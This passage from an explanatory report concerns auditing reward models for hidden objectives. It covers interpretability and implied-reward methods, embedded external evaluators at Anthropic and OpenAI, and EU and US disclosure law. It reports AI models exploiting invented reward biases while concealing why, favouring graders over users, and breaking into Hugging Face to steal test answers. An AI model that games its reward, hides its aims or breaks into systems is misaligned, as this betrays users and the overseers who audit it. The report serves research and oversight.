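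Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. In Anthropic's original experiment, these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, they almost never did.

The model's odd behaviour was still easy to see. For example, one of its answers mentions that "July has 31.0 days". Questioning the model did not reveal why it did such things, or that dozens of its quirks had the same cause.

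An auditor who had the list of biases could check for each one directly. The researchers did this for ten biases by writing 100 prompts for each and having a language model judge the answers. Examining a reward model is one way to compile such a list, so this is the experiment's best support for publishing reward models. But the experiment used no real reward model. The biases were invented, and the reward was a count. Nobody had to discover the biases by examining scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the list an auditor would have found.

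### What did the model's internal activity show?

The researchers then analyzed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. They used an autoencoder that another organization had already trained on the ordinary Llama model, and examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's replies.

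One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding a country's population, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had connected the different quirks to what it had learned about reward models.

However, an auditor might not have recognized what the feature meant. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, though also to text about AI. The researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, and they didn't run a new contest with teams who didn't know. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

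This method needs the weights of the finished policy, not those of a reward model. When the goal is to find a hidden aim in a deployed assistant, the experiment therefore supports access to the assistant and its training data more than it supports publishing the reward model.

### Estimating the reward from two checkpoints

If the reward model is unavailable, an auditor can estimate the reward by comparing saved copies of the language model from before and after training. The implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives it divided by the probability the earlier model gives it, where β is the weight that training put on staying close to the earlier model. ReMiss and Emulated Disalignment both use this relationship.

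With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, a 2-point lead in score makes answer A about 55 times as likely relative to answer B. An auditor who has the checkpoints from just before and just after this training, and knows β, gets the right gap:

0.5 · log 55 ≈ 2.

In practice, the estimate can easily be wrong. If the earlier checkpoint predates a round of supervised fine-tuning that made A 10 times as likely relative to B, the ratio is about 550 and the estimated gap is 3.2. If the developer stopped reinforcement learning early, when the ratio had reached only 7, the estimate is 1.0. An auditor who doesn't know β can tell which answer training favoured but not the size of the gap.

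A more basic limitation is that the formula produces an implied reward for any two models, even if the developer trained them without one. The implied reward describes how the model's behaviour changed, but doesn't prove that a reward caused the change.

This can be an advantage when auditing a finished assistant, because the comparison includes the effects of checkable tasks, written rules and DPO, which the reward model alone would not show. But the comparison can't reveal a reward model error that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit, and that error might matter in the next round of training.

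The auditor also has to choose which answers to compare. With the model that exploits 52 biases, comparing recipes with and without chocolate should reveal a shift, but only if the auditor thinks to test for chocolate. Finding no shifts on a few dozen topics could therefore create the same false sense of security that Michaud and colleagues warned about.

Anyone can make such comparisons for open-weight families like Llama and Gemma, whose developers publish versions from before and after chat training. Outsiders don't have the checkpoints behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't use the method on those systems without the company's cooperation.

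### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also give outside evaluators access without publishing anything. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share all its safety information publicly because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A reward model would fall under training information. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access.

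METR's six-member team has Anthropic laptops and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can still require METR to remove certain categories of information, including details of Anthropic's model architectures, but METR can say publicly whether it considers the removals justified.

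These terms are better than those of an earlier METR review of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

Deeper access for auditors does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't check, whereas anyone who doubts a finding about a public reward model can download the model and repeat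 the test.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced the company's own arrangements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access.

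| Evaluator | Company | Access announced | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can remove some categories of information |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | First phase covers one reinforcement-learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence |
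| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts from training and testing | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals | Work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

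### Do any of these arrangements cover reward models?

The access descriptions in the table neither mention nor exclude reward models. OpenAI's general list, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes model checkpoints, source code and training data, which could be read to cover a reward model and the preference pairs used to train it. Anthropic's employee-like access might include its reward models if METR asked to see them.

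Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the assignment closest to auditing a reward. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, the first of which is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. The answer depends on which behaviour earned reward. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. As a model gets better at satisfying its grader, an auditor can learn more by examining that grader.

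But the access may be too narrow to settle the question. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

METR's access to transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run could be more useful than a reward model, if the transcripts include the rewards. They would show which answers the policy wrote and the reward each one received, including on checkable tasks. With a reward model alone, an auditor has to guess which answers came up in training. But an auditor can use a reward model to score answers the policy never wrote, and so look for errors that a later policy might learn to exploit.

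METR has asked for similar information after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal METR made after OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a test. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced such behaviour. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests testing a suspected cause by removing parts of the training data and measuring how the behaviour changes, which someone with only a reward model can't do.

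Private access can also let evaluators test models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for risks that arise while a company is still developing it and using it internally. Publishing a reward model along with the finished assistant would also be too late for those risks. Some evaluators have already tested models before this point. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

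### What do EU and US state laws require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't mention reward models, but it requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public can't. Many open-weight developers are exempt from this duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

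A description of what a model is designed to optimize for could reasonably include its reward model, but a written description wouldn't let anyone test the reward model's scores. The European Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether this power covers a separate reward model used only in training.

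Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. A 2024 California law, AB 2013, similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including data used for fine-tuning. Such a summary might reveal that a company used human preference data, but it wouldn't show which answers people preferred. Another California law, SB 53 of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and how far they involve outside evaluators. As enacted, neither California law requires a company to publish a reward model or give evaluators access to one.
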